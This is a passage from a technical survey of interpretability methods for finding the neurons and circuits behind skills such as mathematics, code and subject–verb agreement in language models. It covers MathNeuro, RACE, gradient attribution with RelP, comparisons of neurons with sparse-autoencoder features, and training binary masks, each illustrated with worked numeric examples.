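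A few neurons shared across tasks can cause most of the damage when a task's top-scoring neurons are zeroed. In *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026) used a gradient-based score to select the top 0.5 percent of neurons for each of seven tasks, including law, medicine, mathematics and translation, in seven models. In Qwen3-8B, only 316 of the 5,529 neurons on each task's list were on all seven lists, yet zeroing the neurons on one list brought performance on nearly every task close to zero. Once Onami and colleagues removed the shared neurons from the lists, zeroing the rest harmed only the task they came from, in all seven models. Some of the accuracy figures need caution. On one set of law questions, zeroing random neurons in Qwen3-8B raised accuracy from 14 to 44 percent, probably because the model formatted its answers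 differently.

### MathNeuro: subtracting one list from another

MathNeuro, which Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Math Neurosurgery*, introduced, applies the same idea to single weights. It starts from Wanda, a method for shrinking models by deleting the weights that matter least. Wanda gives the weight in row i and column j of a matrix the score

S_ij = |W_ij| × ‖X_j‖

where X_j is the j-th input to the matrix and ‖X_j‖ is the square root of the sum of its squares over the tokens. If an input takes the values 3 and 4 on a two-token text, ‖X_j‖ is 5, and a weight of −0.2 that multiplies it scores 1. A weight of 0.5 on an input with a norm of 1 scores only 0.5. A small weight can therefore matter more than a large one if its input is strong.

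Wanda deletes the weights with the lowest scores. Christ and colleagues look for the highest ones, in four steps.

1. Add up each weight's scores over a sample of mathematics problems, usually 500.
2. Do the same for a sample of other text, either reading-comprehension questions or MMLU.
3. In each layer, take the top K percent of weights from each ranking.
4. Remove from the mathematics list every weight that is also on the other list.

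The filtering leaves a set of individual weights rather than whole neurons. A weight's size is the same in both rankings, so any difference between the rankings must come from the size of the weight's input, ‖X_j‖. The method therefore finds weights whose inputs are stronger on mathematics than on other text.

Christ and colleagues tried eight values of K, from 0.01 to 15 percent, and reported the best one for each model. The best K for deleting mathematics was 1 percent in Llama 3.1 8B but 15 percent in Llama 3.2 1B. Subtraction cut the smaller model's 15 percent list to between 1.5 and 1.8 percent of all parameters, so more than four-fifths of the weights that ranked highest on mathematics ranked equally high on other text. Choosing K by its results makes the method look somewhat better than it would with K fixed in advance.

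They tested five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Setting the selected weights to zero nearly eliminated the models' ability to solve GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Reading comprehension and general knowledge fell about as much as they did after deleting the same number of random weights. Scores also fell on other mathematics tests not used to select the weights, but mostly held up on tests of language and common sense. Deleting the top weights without first filtering out the general ones, as an inverted Wanda would, destroyed the models' mathematical ability along with all the other abilities tested.

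LAPE gave inconsistent results across models with mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge as its three classes. Unlike MathNeuro, LAPE ignores how much a neuron contributes, but it also selects whole neurons rather than individual weights, so comparing the two methods doesn't isolate the effect of the score.

Strengthening the selected weights had a smaller effect. Multiplying them by 1.1, or by 1.01 in the 8B model, raised GSM8K accuracy by 3 to 6 percentage points, or 6 to 12 of the 200 test questions. In *LLM Parameters for Math Across Languages*, Shomali, Victor and colleagues (2026) repeated the procedure in English, German, French and Hindi and read the answers that improved. The model's reasoning had hardly changed, and most of the gains came from corrected arithmetic.

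Shomali and colleagues also deleted random portions of the selected weights and found that mathematics accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the share they deleted. This suggests that no small subset of those weights accounts for most of the effect. In one case, deleting a very small set of weights from Qwen3 4B raised its English GSM8K score considerably, mainly because the model then followed the expected answer format better. A benchmark score can therefore rise or fall without any change in the skill.

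### RACE: how much a neuron adds to its layer's output

*RACE* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) scores whole neurons by how consistently each one's contribution points in the same direction as the layer's total output. It comes from a different group than the 2022 skill-neuron paper. The method needs no gradients, so it takes little compute. It also covers attention outputs, but this account focuses on the feed-forward layers, where it works better.

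**Measuring one contribution.** RACE takes neuron j's contribution to the residual stream, h_j d_j, and measures how far it reaches in the direction of m, the layer's total output:

e_j = h_j × (d_j · u), where u = m / ‖m‖

Suppose the residual stream has only two dimensions and the layer adds m = (3, 4), which has length 5 and direction u = (0.6, 0.8). A neuron with activation 2 and output vector (1, 0.5) gets e = 2 × (0.6 + 0.4) = 2. Another neuron with activation 4 and output vector (0.8, −0.6) gets e = 4 × (0.48 − 0.48) = 0, because its output vector is at right angles to m and other neurons cancel its effect.

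The values of e for all the neurons in a layer add up to the length of m, so the neuron with e = 2 contributes two of the five units. A neuron with a strongly negative activation can score high if its output vector points away from m, because the two minus signs cancel. A ranking by average activation would put such a neuron at the bottom.

**Combining many tokens.** For code and mathematics, the model writes out its solutions and RACE records e at every generated token. It then calculates a cautious estimate of each neuron's average. With n values of e, their mean ē and the sum SS of their squared distances from the mean, the default settings give

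centre = n ē / (n + 1)

B = 1 + SS/2 + n ē² / (2(n + 1))

spread = √[ B / ((1 + n/2)(1 + n)) ]

score = centre − t × spread, or 0 if this is negative

Here t is the 95th percentile of Student's t distribution with n + 2 degrees of freedom. The result is a lower credible bound, meaning that the neuron's true average has a 95 percent probability of being above it, given the data and the method's assumptions.

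Suppose the neuron from the example has values of 2, 3, 2 and 1 at four tokens. The mean is 2 and SS is 2, so the centre is 1.6, B is 3.6 and the spread is √(3.6/15) ≈ 0.49. With t = 1.94, the score is 1.6 − 0.95 = 0.65. A neuron with values of 8, 0, 0 and 0 has the same mean, but its SS is 48 and its spread is 1.33. Its bound is about −1, so its score is 0.

This preference for steady neurons weakens as the sample grows. For the code benchmark MBPP+, Wang, Liu and colleagues collected 98,560 tokens from the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B. If the two patterns above repeated over that many tokens, the steady neuron would score 2.00 and the erratic one 1.98. The cautious bound mainly helps with small samples, and with large ones the ranking is close to a ranking by average e.

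RACE ranks the neurons in each layer separately and takes the same number from each. Scores are generally higher in later layers, so taking the top scorers across the whole model would select mostly late neurons.

**Removing general neurons.** The last step repeats the scoring on WikiText-2 and marks the top neurons in each layer as general. RACE then selects neurons in order from the code ranking, skipping the marked ones, until it has enough. Each layer of Qwen3-4B has 9,728 neurons, so 1 percent is about 97. Suppose the neuron from the example ranks 60th in its layer on code, and the researcher excludes the top 97 on WikiText-2. RACE keeps the neuron if it ranks 300th on WikiText-2, but if it ranks 45th, RACE takes the next neuron on the code list instead.

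The choice of general text seems to matter little. When Wang, Liu and colleagues replaced WikiText-2 with 10,000 web pages, accuracy after suppression changed by at most about 3 percentage points on any benchmark.

### What suppressing the neurons did

They tested the selected neurons by setting their activations to zero. For comparison, they also selected the same number of neurons per layer by mean activation, using the same filter. The table gives percentage accuracy for Qwen3-4B with 1 percent of the neurons in each feed-forward layer suppressed. They chose the code neurons using MBPP+ and the mathematics neurons using MATH-500, so HumanEval+ and AMC, which contain different problems, are the fairer tests.

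| Benchmark | Unmodified | Code neurons, mean activation | Code neurons, RACE | Maths neurons, mean activation | Maths neurons, RACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ (Python) | 82.3 | 11.4 | 3.2 | 65.6 | 70.2 |
| HumanEval+ (Python) | 83.5 | 12.2 | 1.2 | 48.2 | 67.5 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 94.4 | 88.7 | 85.4 | 58.4 | 29.0 |
| AMC (competition mathematics) | 87.3 | 72.1 | 75.1 | 47.8 | 11.9 |
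| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 81.4 | 82.6 | 82.4 | 79.8 | 77.8 |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 45.5 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 40.9 | 40.4 |

For code, the simple average works nearly as well as RACE. It removes most of the models' programming ability with similar side effects, which suggests that much of the effect comes from the filter. RACE is clearly better for mathematics, because the neurons it selects matter far more for AMC and less for programming.

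The gap between RACE and mean activation is smaller in OLMo-3.1-32B, a model eight times as large. Suppressing 1 percent of the neurons per layer lowered AMC accuracy from 79.9 percent to 14.2 percent with RACE and 21.6 percent with mean activation. In the same order, MATH-500 accuracy ended at 56.8 and 63.9 percent, and MMLU-Redux accuracy fell from 84.7 percent to 82.7 and 81.3 percent. Suppressing 5 percent left accuracy at 7.5 and 10.5 percent on AMC, 6.7 and 14.7 percent on MATH-500, and 77.8 and 75.7 percent on MMLU-Redux. RACE consistently lowered accuracy more on the two math tests and less on MMLU-Redux, but a researcher with little time would lose only a modest amount by averaging activations instead.

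RACE also leaves out neurons that consistently push against the layer's output, though these can matter as much as neurons that add to it. Wang, Liu and colleagues suppressed five unfiltered neurons per layer of Qwen3-4B, chosen by their contributions on mathematics problems. Suppressing the neurons that added most to the output lowered MATH-500 accuracy to 63.6 percent, while suppressing those that pushed against it most lowered accuracy to 56.0 percent.

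Wang, Liu and colleagues ran a narrower test on a single habit of style. Python programmers often build a list in one line with a comprehension, such as [n * 2 for n in numbers], instead of a longer loop. The researchers scored neurons on 1,000 statements containing comprehensions, filtered them against WikiText-2 and suppressed ten per feed-forward layer. This reduced the number of MBPP+ solutions with a comprehension from 55 to 16, while suppressing the same number of general code neurons reduced it only to 44.

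Of the solutions that still used a comprehension, 87.5 percent were correct, compared with 92.7 percent before. That figure excludes failed attempts to write one. In one published example, the altered model wrote [num**2] where it needed a full comprehension over a list. Some of the fall in comprehension use may therefore come from failed attempts rather than a change of style.

### Why HumanEval+ collapsed and MBPP+ did not

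The results without the filter are harder to explain. Suppressing the five feed-forward neurons per layer with the highest RACE scores for code, 180 in total, lowered accuracy on HumanEval+ from 83.54 percent to 0. Accuracy on MBPP+, the benchmark used to compute the RACE scores, fell only from 82.28 to 74.34 percent. Both benchmarks involve writing short Python functions.

Wang, Liu and colleagues take the drop to 0 on HumanEval+, a benchmark they had not used for scoring, as a sign that the scores capture programming in general. But the model still solves three-quarters of MBPP+, so it can still program. The suppressed neurons more likely provide something that is necessary for every HumanEval+ answer but not for most MBPP+ answers. The score of exactly 0 supports this, because a model that had merely become worse at programming would probably still solve a few of the easiest of the 164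 problems. The difference could be connected with the format, since HumanEval+ gives the model the opening lines of a function to complete, while MBPP+ describes the task in words. Reading the failed answers, or presenting the HumanEval+ problems in the MBPP+ format, would help settle the question.

Two other results support this reading. Ranking by mean activation produced nearly the same pattern, with HumanEval+ at 3.7 percent and MBPP+ at 81.8 percent, so the collapse does not depend on how RACE measures contributions. Suppressing the 180 neurons also raised perplexity by 264 percent on MBPP+ and by 741 percent on WikiText-2. The neurons matter more for predicting Wikipedia articles than code, which makes them general neurons.

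The ordinary benchmarks did not show this damage. MMLU-Redux stayed at 81.8 percent and MATH-500 at 92.8. The paper's specificity index, the logarithm of the ratio of average loss on the target benchmarks to average loss on the others, is 2.91 for this unfiltered set and 2.65 for the filtered code neurons in the table. An index built from a few benchmarks can therefore be higher for a set of general neurons than for a filtered set. A perplexity check on ordinary text can catch this error with little compute.

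With the filter, the results on the two programming benchmarks are closer to what one would expect. Suppressing about 10 neurons per layer lowers the MBPP+ score to 75.9 percent and leaves HumanEval+ at 82.9 percent. With about 49 suppressed per layer, MBPP+ falls to 59.3 percent and HumanEval+ to 40.2 percent, and with 97 per layer both are close to 0. Suppressing 97 per layer raises perplexity by 77 percent on MBPP+ but by only 3 percent on WikiText-2.

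### Subtraction or a margin

MathNeuro and RACE both use set subtraction, which removes any unit that ranks high on both the skill and the reference set, however different its two scores are. A margin rule instead compares the two scores. *Uncovering Separable and Composable Skill Mechanisms in Vision-Language Models* (Li and Li, November 2026) uses a margin rule in a method called DISCO, which finds attention heads in models that answer questions about images. It looks for heads for four skills: counting objects, judging their positions, comparing sizes and comparing distances.

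To score a head, they patched in its output from a similar image with a different correct answer and measured how far the model's answer shifted. They then rescaled the scores for each skill to the same average and spread. A head belongs to skill k if

R_k > z and R_k ≥ λ × (its highest score on any other skill)

where R_k is the head's score on skill k, z is a minimum score, and λ sets the margin. With λ above 1, a head has to contribute more to its own skill than to any other. Li and Li tried values from 0 to 5 for each skill and kept the one that gave the best separation between skills.

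The same rule could apply to neuron scores. The table below shows four invented neurons. Subtraction treats any score of 3 or more as high, and the margin rule uses λ = 1.5 with the same minimum score of 3.

| Neuron | Score on mathematics | Highest score on another skill | Subtraction | Margin rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 9.0 | 3.5 | discards | keeps |
| Q | 3.2 | 2.9 | keeps | discards |
| R | 6.0 | 6.0 | discards | discards |
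| S | 4.0 | 0.5 | keeps | keeps |

Subtraction discards P, the strongest mathematics neuron, because P also contributes a little to something else. It keeps Q, which is barely more useful for mathematics than for the other skill, because Q falls between the two cut-offs. The margin rule keeps P and discards Q.

Li and Li compared the two approaches in the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-VL. They measured separability, which is the effect of disrupting a skill's heads on that skill minus the largest effect on any other skill, after correcting for the effect of disrupting random heads. Choosing the 20 highest-scoring heads for each skill gave an average separability of −4.7 percentage points, so on average these heads affected some other skill more than their own. Removing the heads that appeared on more than one skill's list raised the average to 8.4. The margin rule reached 23.5 with one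 value of λ for all skills and 28.4 with a separate value for each.

The comparison somewhat favours the margin rule, because the researchers chose λ to maximise separability, although they measured the final results on different questions. The rule could also select more or fewer than 20 heads. Still, the gap is large enough to make the rule worth trying on neurons. Nobody has yet shown that it works as well on neurons, which number in the hundreds of thousands.

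A margin also requires scores on a common scale. MathNeuro's totals grow with the length of the texts, and RACE's values depend on the size of the layer's output, which may differ between code and Wikipedia articles. The ratio of two raw scores would therefore partly reflect differences in text length and output size. Subtraction avoids this because it uses only ranks.

Both rules discard R, which mathematics and another skill need equally. That is right if a researcher wants to disable mathematics and spare other skills. But if the aim is to find everything mathematics needs, discarding R is a mistake, and the remaining neurons will probably not be sufficient for the skill. In Llama 3.2 1B, MathNeuro's subtraction removed most of the weights that contributed strongly to mathematics.

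Which neurons count as general depends on the reference text. WikiText-2 contains little code or mathematics, so filtering against it keeps the neurons that code and mathematics share. This may explain why suppressing RACE's filtered mathematics neurons lowered HumanEval+ from 83.5 to 67.5 percent, and why suppressing its code neurons lowered AMC from 87.3 to 75.1 percent. Adding mathematics problems to the reference set would probably make the code neurons more specific but also remove neurons that programming needs.

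## Scoring neurons with gradients

RACE measures how much a neuron adds to its own layer's output, but that contribution may have little effect on later layers. Gradient attribution estimates the neuron's effect on the performance measure M through all the later layers. Ablating neurons one at a time would measure this effect more directly, but it would require running the model again for every neuron, while a single backward pass scores them all.

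### Choosing a baseline

Multiplying a neuron's activation by its gradient estimates the effect of setting the activation to zero. A researcher can also compare the activation with some other baseline value, h'_j. Then

score(j) = (h_j − h'_j) × ∂M/∂h_j

estimates how much M would fall if the activation went from h_j to h'_j. In attribution patching, the baseline is the neuron's activation on a matched prompt with a different answer, such as "The parent" for "The parents".

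Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2.5 on both prompts and a gradient of 0.4. Its score is 1.0 with the zero baseline and 0 with the matched prompt as the baseline. Neurons with nearly constant activations, like those Yavuz found in the capital-city questions, can therefore rank high with the zero baseline and low with the matched prompt.

### Why one gradient can mislead

A gradient describes the slope at the neuron's present activation. If M has levelled off there, the slope is small even when the neuron matters a great deal. Take the function

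M(h) = h / (1 + h)

At h = 4, M is 0.8, and zeroing the neuron would reduce M to 0. But the slope there is 1/(1 + 4)² = 0.04, so activation times gradient predicts a drop of only 4 × 0.04 = 0.16.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced for a network's inputs, averages the slope along the whole path from the baseline to the present value. Applied to a neuron with n steps, it becomes

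IG(j) = (h_j − h'_j) × average over k = 1, …, n of [ ∂M/∂h_j at h'_j + (k/n)(h_j − h'_j) ]

With four steps, the slopes at 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 0.25, 0.111, 0.063 and 0.04. Their average is 0.116, and multiplying by 4 gives 0.46. More steps bring the estimate closer to the true value, but each step requires its own backward pass.

| Method | Backward passes | Estimated loss from zeroing |
|---|---|---|
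| Activation × gradient | 1 | 0.16 |
| Integrated gradients, 4 steps | 4 | 0.46 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 10 | 0.63 |
| Integrated gradients, 100 steps | 100 | 0.78 |
| True value | – | 0.80 |

Scoring hundreds of thousands of neurons in ten passes requires moving many of them along the path together, which changes what the score means. Suppose M = min(1, A + B), and neurons A and B both have an activation of 1. Either one is enough to keep M at 1, so each has a gradient of 0, and zeroing either one alone has no effect. If both move from 0 to 1 together, the gradient for each is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so each neuron scores 0.5. In this example, moving the neurons together reveals a pair of backups that testing them one at a time would miss. The two scores also add up to the full change in M. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness,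 but it is unrelated to the completeness score of a circuit.

### RelP: changing the backward pass

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, deal with the same problem in a single backward pass. RelP, short for relevance patching, runs the model normally but treats some quantities as constants when it calculates the gradient:

RelP(j) = (h_j − h'_j) × ∂M*/∂h_j

where M* is the performance measure with these constants in place. For a model such as Llama, there are four rules.

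1. In the normalisation steps, the number that the vector is divided by is a constant.
2. The nonlinear function in the gate has the form x × σ(x), where σ(x) lies between 0 and 1. The factor σ(x) is a constant.
3. The attention weights, which set how much each position draws from the others, are constants.
4. Where two varying quantities multiply each other, as in a gated layer, the gradient is halved.

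The halving in the fourth rule prevents double counting. If the gate gives 3 and the W_up row gives 2, the activation is 6. Multiplying each factor by its own gradient gives 3 × 2 = 6 and 2 × 3 = 6, or 12 in total. Without the halving, a path's score would double at every gated layer it passes through.

The function M = h/(1 + h) shows how treating the divisor as a constant helps with saturation. At h = 4, fixing the divisor at 5 gives a slope of 1/5, so the estimated effect of reducing h to 0 is 4 × 1/5 = 0.8, which is exact. The estimate is less accurate with other baselines. Reducing h from 4 to 1 lowers M by 0.3, but RelP gives an estimate of 0.6 and the ordinary gradient gives 0.12. RelP also fixes the attention weights, so a neuron's score omits its effect on the attention weights of later heads.

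Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared the estimates with the effects measured by activation patching in eight models, using 100 pairs of sentences in which the model has to identify who receives an object. For feed-forward layer outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the measured effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. They summed the scores over each layer's output, so the test doesn't show how well RelP ranks single neurons.

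### How close to linear single neurons are

A model's output responds much more linearly to changes in single neurons than to changes in whole layers. *Neuron Empirical Gradient* (Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga, 2024) shifted the activations of randomly chosen neurons in steps of 0.2 and recorded the probability of the correct answer to factual questions. It counted a neuron as linear if the shift and the change in probability had a correlation of at least 0.95 for shifts of up to 2 in either direction. Between 92 and 97 percent of the tested neurons were linear in six of the seven models, but only 65 percent were in Qwen2.5-7B.

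One gradient should therefore give a reasonable estimate of the effect of zeroing most neurons with activations between −2 and 2. The estimates get worse when the shifts are larger or many neurons shift at once. This may explain why attribution patching fails on the output of a whole layer, where many numbers change together and by larger amounts. When Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga shifted 4,096 neurons together by up to 0.5, however, the predicted and actual changes still had a correlation of at least 0.7 in the two models they tested.

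The paper's method, NeurGrad, multiplies the gradient by the sign of the activation, because the ordinary gradient was close to the measured slope in size but often had the opposite sign. This mismatch is puzzling, since for a small enough shift the slope must equal the gradient, including its sign. The correction would make sense if the experiments counted a shift away from zero as positive. Anyone reusing NeurGrad should check the sign on a few neurons first.

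They also used these gradients to predict answers in 22 multiple-choice tasks. For each possible answer, they estimated the gradient of its probability with respect to each neuron. They then chose an answer by a vote among the neurons whose gradient was consistently highest, or consistently lowest, for the correct answer. In Llama2-7B, 17 of the 21 tasks with a published neuron count reached their best accuracy with 256 neurons or fewer. The other four were sorting news by topic, commonsense questions and two tests of factual knowledge.

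The small set of 256 neurons isn't the only one that predicts the answers. Groups of 64 neurons from much lower in the ranking also predicted them, and even the lowest-ranked groups did better than guessing. Because this test uses only gradients, it shows that the neurons predict the answer, but not that the model could answer with those neurons alone.

Gradient scores also depend on the wording of the answers. The chosen neurons kept working when the instructions changed, but did much worse when the answer tokens changed. Wang and colleagues' activation-based rankings, however, stayed largely the same when the labels were random words. Gradients were also not generally the better predictor. In the four models with both results, voting by activation was 7 to 15 percentage points more accurate at classifying news. Voting by gradient was more accurate on commonsense and factual questions in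 three of the four, but by less than 3 points.

### About 200 neurons for subject–verb agreement

Arora and colleagues used gradient scores to find neurons for subject–verb agreement. Their four sentence patterns ranged from "The parents" to "The secretaries near the cars", where the model has to choose a verb that agrees with "secretaries" rather than "cars". For each pattern, they scored the units of Llama 3.1 8B on 300 pairs of sentences that differed only in whether one noun was singular or plural. They kept the highest-scoring units and used mean ablation to measure faithfulness and completeness on 40 new pairs.

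When the researchers scored with integrated gradients, circuits made of neurons were a hundred times smaller than circuits made of entries of the layer's output. Switching to RelP made the circuits even smaller, including the nearly ideal circuit of about 200 neurons, and took one backward pass instead of ten. RelP also did better when the researchers used only the original sentences and a baseline of zero. This setup is useful for skills such as writing code, where matched pairs are hard to construct.

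The figure of 200 counts a neuron separately at each token position, so the number of different neurons is somewhat lower. For example, in the pattern with "near the cars", one neuron in layer 19 is counted at the subject, the preposition and the last noun. The attention layers kept working normally, so these neurons do not carry out agreement by themselves.

RelP's advantage doesn't extend to every setting. Arora and colleagues also tested it on a benchmark for finding connections between larger components (attention heads and whole feed-forward layers). The benchmark measures how far faithfulness is from 1, averaged over circuits of different sizes, so lower is better. Averaged over five tasks, RelP and attribution patching both scored 0.08, the better version of integrated gradients scored 0.10, and random selection scored 0.74.

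For arithmetic, they combined gradient scores with labels. They ran the instruction-tuned version of the model on all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99, and looked for neurons whose RelP scores separated sums ending in a given digit from the rest. For each of the ten digits, they found a neuron whose score was higher for a random sum with that ending than for a random sum without it either at least 90 percent of the time or at most 10 percent of the time. Such a neuron's contribution depends on the last digit, which is more informative than a high score on arithmetic in general.

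They also had to manually remove twelve general neurons, which appeared in the circuits for every dataset and at many positions.

### Gradients propose, ablation confirms

A high gradient score is still an estimate, and *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a hypothesis to test. The team studied subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1B, a small open model, using sentence openings such as "The key to the cabinet". They found candidate neurons with RelP and added a few by hand from another analysis, for a total of 21. They then removed three that made almost no difference, leaving 18 neurons and one attention head.

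Ten of the neurons act at the subject, where they respond strongly to plurals. The attention head carries this information to the end of the phrase, where the other eight neurons affect the choice of verb. Some of these eight make the correct verb less likely, so a researcher who looks only at positive scores could miss part of the mechanism.

Yao and colleagues measured the log-probability of the correct verb minus that of the wrong one, which was 3.48 in the intact model. Mean ablation of the circuit lowered this difference to 0.76, a loss of 78 percent, which they report as the circuit's necessity. To test sufficiency, they replaced the circuit's activations with those from the matching sentence, such as "The keys to the cabinet", and the difference fell to −2.29. Changing the sentence itself would have lowered it to −3.48, so replacing the circuit's activations produced 83 percent of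 the full change.

The circuit also worked on 80 sentences from Wikipedia, with a necessity of 73 percent and a sufficiency of 82 percent. It failed when an adverb such as "often" came just before the verb, possibly because the eight later neurons depend on the kind of word at that position.

The neurons behind a skill can also change while the skill stays the same. Pythia-1B learned subject-verb agreement within the first 2 percent of its training, but at first it used different attention heads and many more neurons at the subject than it did later. A list of skill neurons from one version of a model may therefore be out of date for the next, even if both versions score equally well.

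### Neurons or learned features

Many researchers doubt that neurons are the right unit, because one neuron can serve several purposes. A common alternative is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Each direction, called a feature, can combine many neurons. Arora and colleagues found that circuits built from neurons were as small and faithful as those built from features. In *The Knowledge Microscope*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) found that features were clearly better, though the two studies differ in almost every respect.

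| | Arora and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | subject–verb agreement | recall of facts, such as a country's official language |
| Models | Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma-2 2B and 9B | Gemma-2 2B and 9B |
| How they chose neurons | integrated gradients or RelP | integrated gradients |
| How they chose features | the same methods | highest activation |
| How they removed neurons | mean ablation | zero ablation |
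| How they removed features | mean ablation | rebuilding the activations without them |
| Measure | faithfulness and completeness | fall in the probability of the correct answer |

The disagreement is partly due to the attribution method. With integrated gradients, Arora and colleagues also found that features gave somewhat smaller circuits than neurons. The gap closed only with RelP, which Chen and colleagues did not use.

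Ablation is a bigger problem for the comparison. Chen and colleagues found that removing the features chosen at the output of the feed-forward block lowered the probability of the correct answer by about 85 percent, nearly twice as much as removing the chosen neurons did. But these features describe the whole residual stream, including what earlier layers added, while a neuron adds just one term to it. Rebuilding the activations with a sparse autoencoder also introduces errors. To isolate the effect of removing the features, one would have to rebuild the activations with every feature in place and subtract the drop in probability this causes.

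Their experiment on deleting private information avoids this problem because it changes the model's weights instead of rebuilding its activations. They taught the models invented personal details and then tried to erase them. When asked for the details in different words, the models failed to give them in about 70 percent of cases after feature-based deletion, but in only about 25 percent after neuron-based deletion. The models also still answered about 70 percent of unrelated questions correctly after feature-based deletion, compared with 20 percent after neuron-based deletion. Part of this second advantage may arise because the feature-based method deletes selected weights, while the neuron-based method deletes whole columns. Even so, the results are good evidence that features can be the better unit for individual facts.

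Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, suggest a way to reconcile the results. They studied transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but learn to imitate a feed-forward layer's calculation. In 13 public transcoders, many features were near copies of single neurons, with closely matching input and output weights. In the later layers of the Gemma 3 models, these copies were a minority of the features but accounted for more than half of all feature activity. They were also the only features that reliably reappeared when the researchers retrained a transcoder from a different random start.

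When Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons and trained a small correction to the layer's output, the model's predictions stayed closer to the original than with transcoders. But features represented very specific things much better. For each of 1,500 common two-word phrases, the researchers picked the best feature and the best neuron and checked the text that activated each one most. The feature responded to the right phrase 76 percent of the time, while the neuron almost never did. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as features at their highest activations, but they were harder to interpret at ordinary activations.

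Agreement is a broad skill that the model uses in nearly every sentence, while a single fact is as specific as a two-word phrase. This difference would explain why neurons did well in one study and features in the other. It also fits the finding that factual questions needed more than 256 neurons, while most other tasks did not. Nobody has compared neurons and features on both kinds of task with the same attribution method and the same ablation. Until someone does, neurons are a sensible starting point for broad skills because they don't require training a second network, and features are worth that extra training when the target is a particular fact.

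## Training a mask that keeps only what the skill needs

Gradient attribution scores each neuron while all the others are still working, so the scores can become wrong once a researcher starts switching neurons off. In the earlier example M = min(1, A + B), a ranking based on these scores would discard both neurons, and M would fall from 1 to 0. A learned mask can avoid this because training recalculates the gradients after every change. Once A is off, M depends on B, so B's switch stays on.

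### The objective

Each neuron gets a switch m_j, which is 1 if the mask keeps the neuron and 0 if it doesn't. The model then runs with

m_j h_j + (1 − m_j) c_j

in place of the activation h_j. The constant c_j is 0 for zero ablation and the neuron's average for mean ablation. Finding a keep-mask means choosing the switches that

minimise L(m) + λ × (m_1 + m_2 + … + m_n)

where L(m) is the model's loss on examples of the skill and λ is the price of keeping one neuron. Suppose a researcher has three candidate masks.

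| Neurons kept | Task loss | Total, λ = 0.0001 | Total, λ = 0.001 | Total, λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.05 | 0.100 | 0.55 | 25.05 |
| 40 | 0.15 | 0.154 | 0.19 | 2.15 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.691 | 0.70 | 1.19 |

The lowest penalty favours keeping 500 neurons, the middle one 40 and the highest 10, even though the 10-neuron mask has a loss of 0.69, which is no better than guessing on a two-choice task.

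The task loss is often cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the right answer. *SafeSeek* (2026), which looks for circuits behind safety behaviour, instead penalises differences from the full model's predictions. This should make the masked model reproduce the full model's mistakes as well as its successes. Training on right answers is less useful for explaining what the full model does, because the masked model can outperform it by dropping neurons that favoured wrong answers.

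The choice of c_j affects which neurons the mask keeps. With mean ablation, the mask can drop near-constant neurons, like those in Yavuz's capital questions, with almost no loss in performance. Masks trained with zero ablation may have to keep these neurons, so they tend to include more neurons that the model uses generally, not just for the skill.

### Giving a switch a gradient

Gradient descent can't directly train an on/off switch for each neuron, even if a continuous parameter θ_j controls the switch and turns it on when θ_j is above 0. Moving θ_j from 0.30 to 0.29, for example, leaves the switch on and the loss unchanged. The derivative of the loss with respect to θ_j is 0 everywhere except at the threshold, where it doesn't exist, so gradient descent can't use it to update θ_j.

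If the switches can take any value between 0 and 1, the derivative of the loss with respect to m_j is (h_j − c_j) × ∂L/∂h_j, the same product that gradient attribution uses as a score. However, rounding the switches to 0 or 1 after training can change the model's output. If ten similar neurons finish training at 0.4, together they contribute as much as four whole neurons, but rounding turns all ten off. *SafeSeek* avoids this mismatch between training and testing by using binary switches whenever the model runs.

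Hard-concrete sampling keeps the gradient but pushes the switches towards 0 and 1. Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, took it from earlier work on pruning. At each training step, it draws a random number U between 0 and 1 for every switch and calculates

s = σ( [log(U / (1 − U)) + θ] / β )

m = min(1, max(0, 1.2 s − 0.1))

Here σ is the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and β is a temperature. The second line stretches s slightly beyond the range from 0 to 1 and cuts off the excess, so m can be exactly 0 or exactly 1. With θ = 1 and β = 0.5, the switch is fully off in 10 percent of draws, fully on in 45 percent and somewhere between in the other 45 percent. The number of neurons kept is now random, so the penalty uses the probability that each switch is not 0:

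P(m > 0) = σ(θ + β log 11)

This is a smooth function of θ. As training raises or lowers θ, the draws settle at one end.

The straight-through estimator has no need of random draws. It runs the model with a binary switch but calculates the gradient as if the switch were a sigmoid:

m = hard(θ) + s − stop(s), where s = σ(θ)

The function hard(θ) is 1 if θ is above 0 and 0 otherwise, and stop(s) has the value of s but counts as a constant in the backward pass. With θ = 0.5, s is 0.62 and m = 1 + 0.62 − 0.62 = 1. The gradient of m with respect to θ is s(1 − s) = 0.235.

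Suppose that keeping this neuron lowers the task loss by about 0.02 and adds a penalty of λ = 0.01. The gradient of the total loss is (−0.02 + 0.01) × 0.235 = −0.0024, so gradient descent raises θ and the switch stays on. If keeping the neuron lowered the task loss by only 0.004, the gradient would be +0.0014, and θ would fall step by step until the switch turned off.

A step function with a surrogate gradient is nearly the same thing. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, run the model with the step function and replace its missing derivative with that of a sigmoid:

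∂m/∂θ ≈ (1/T) × σ(θ/T) × (1 − σ(θ/T))

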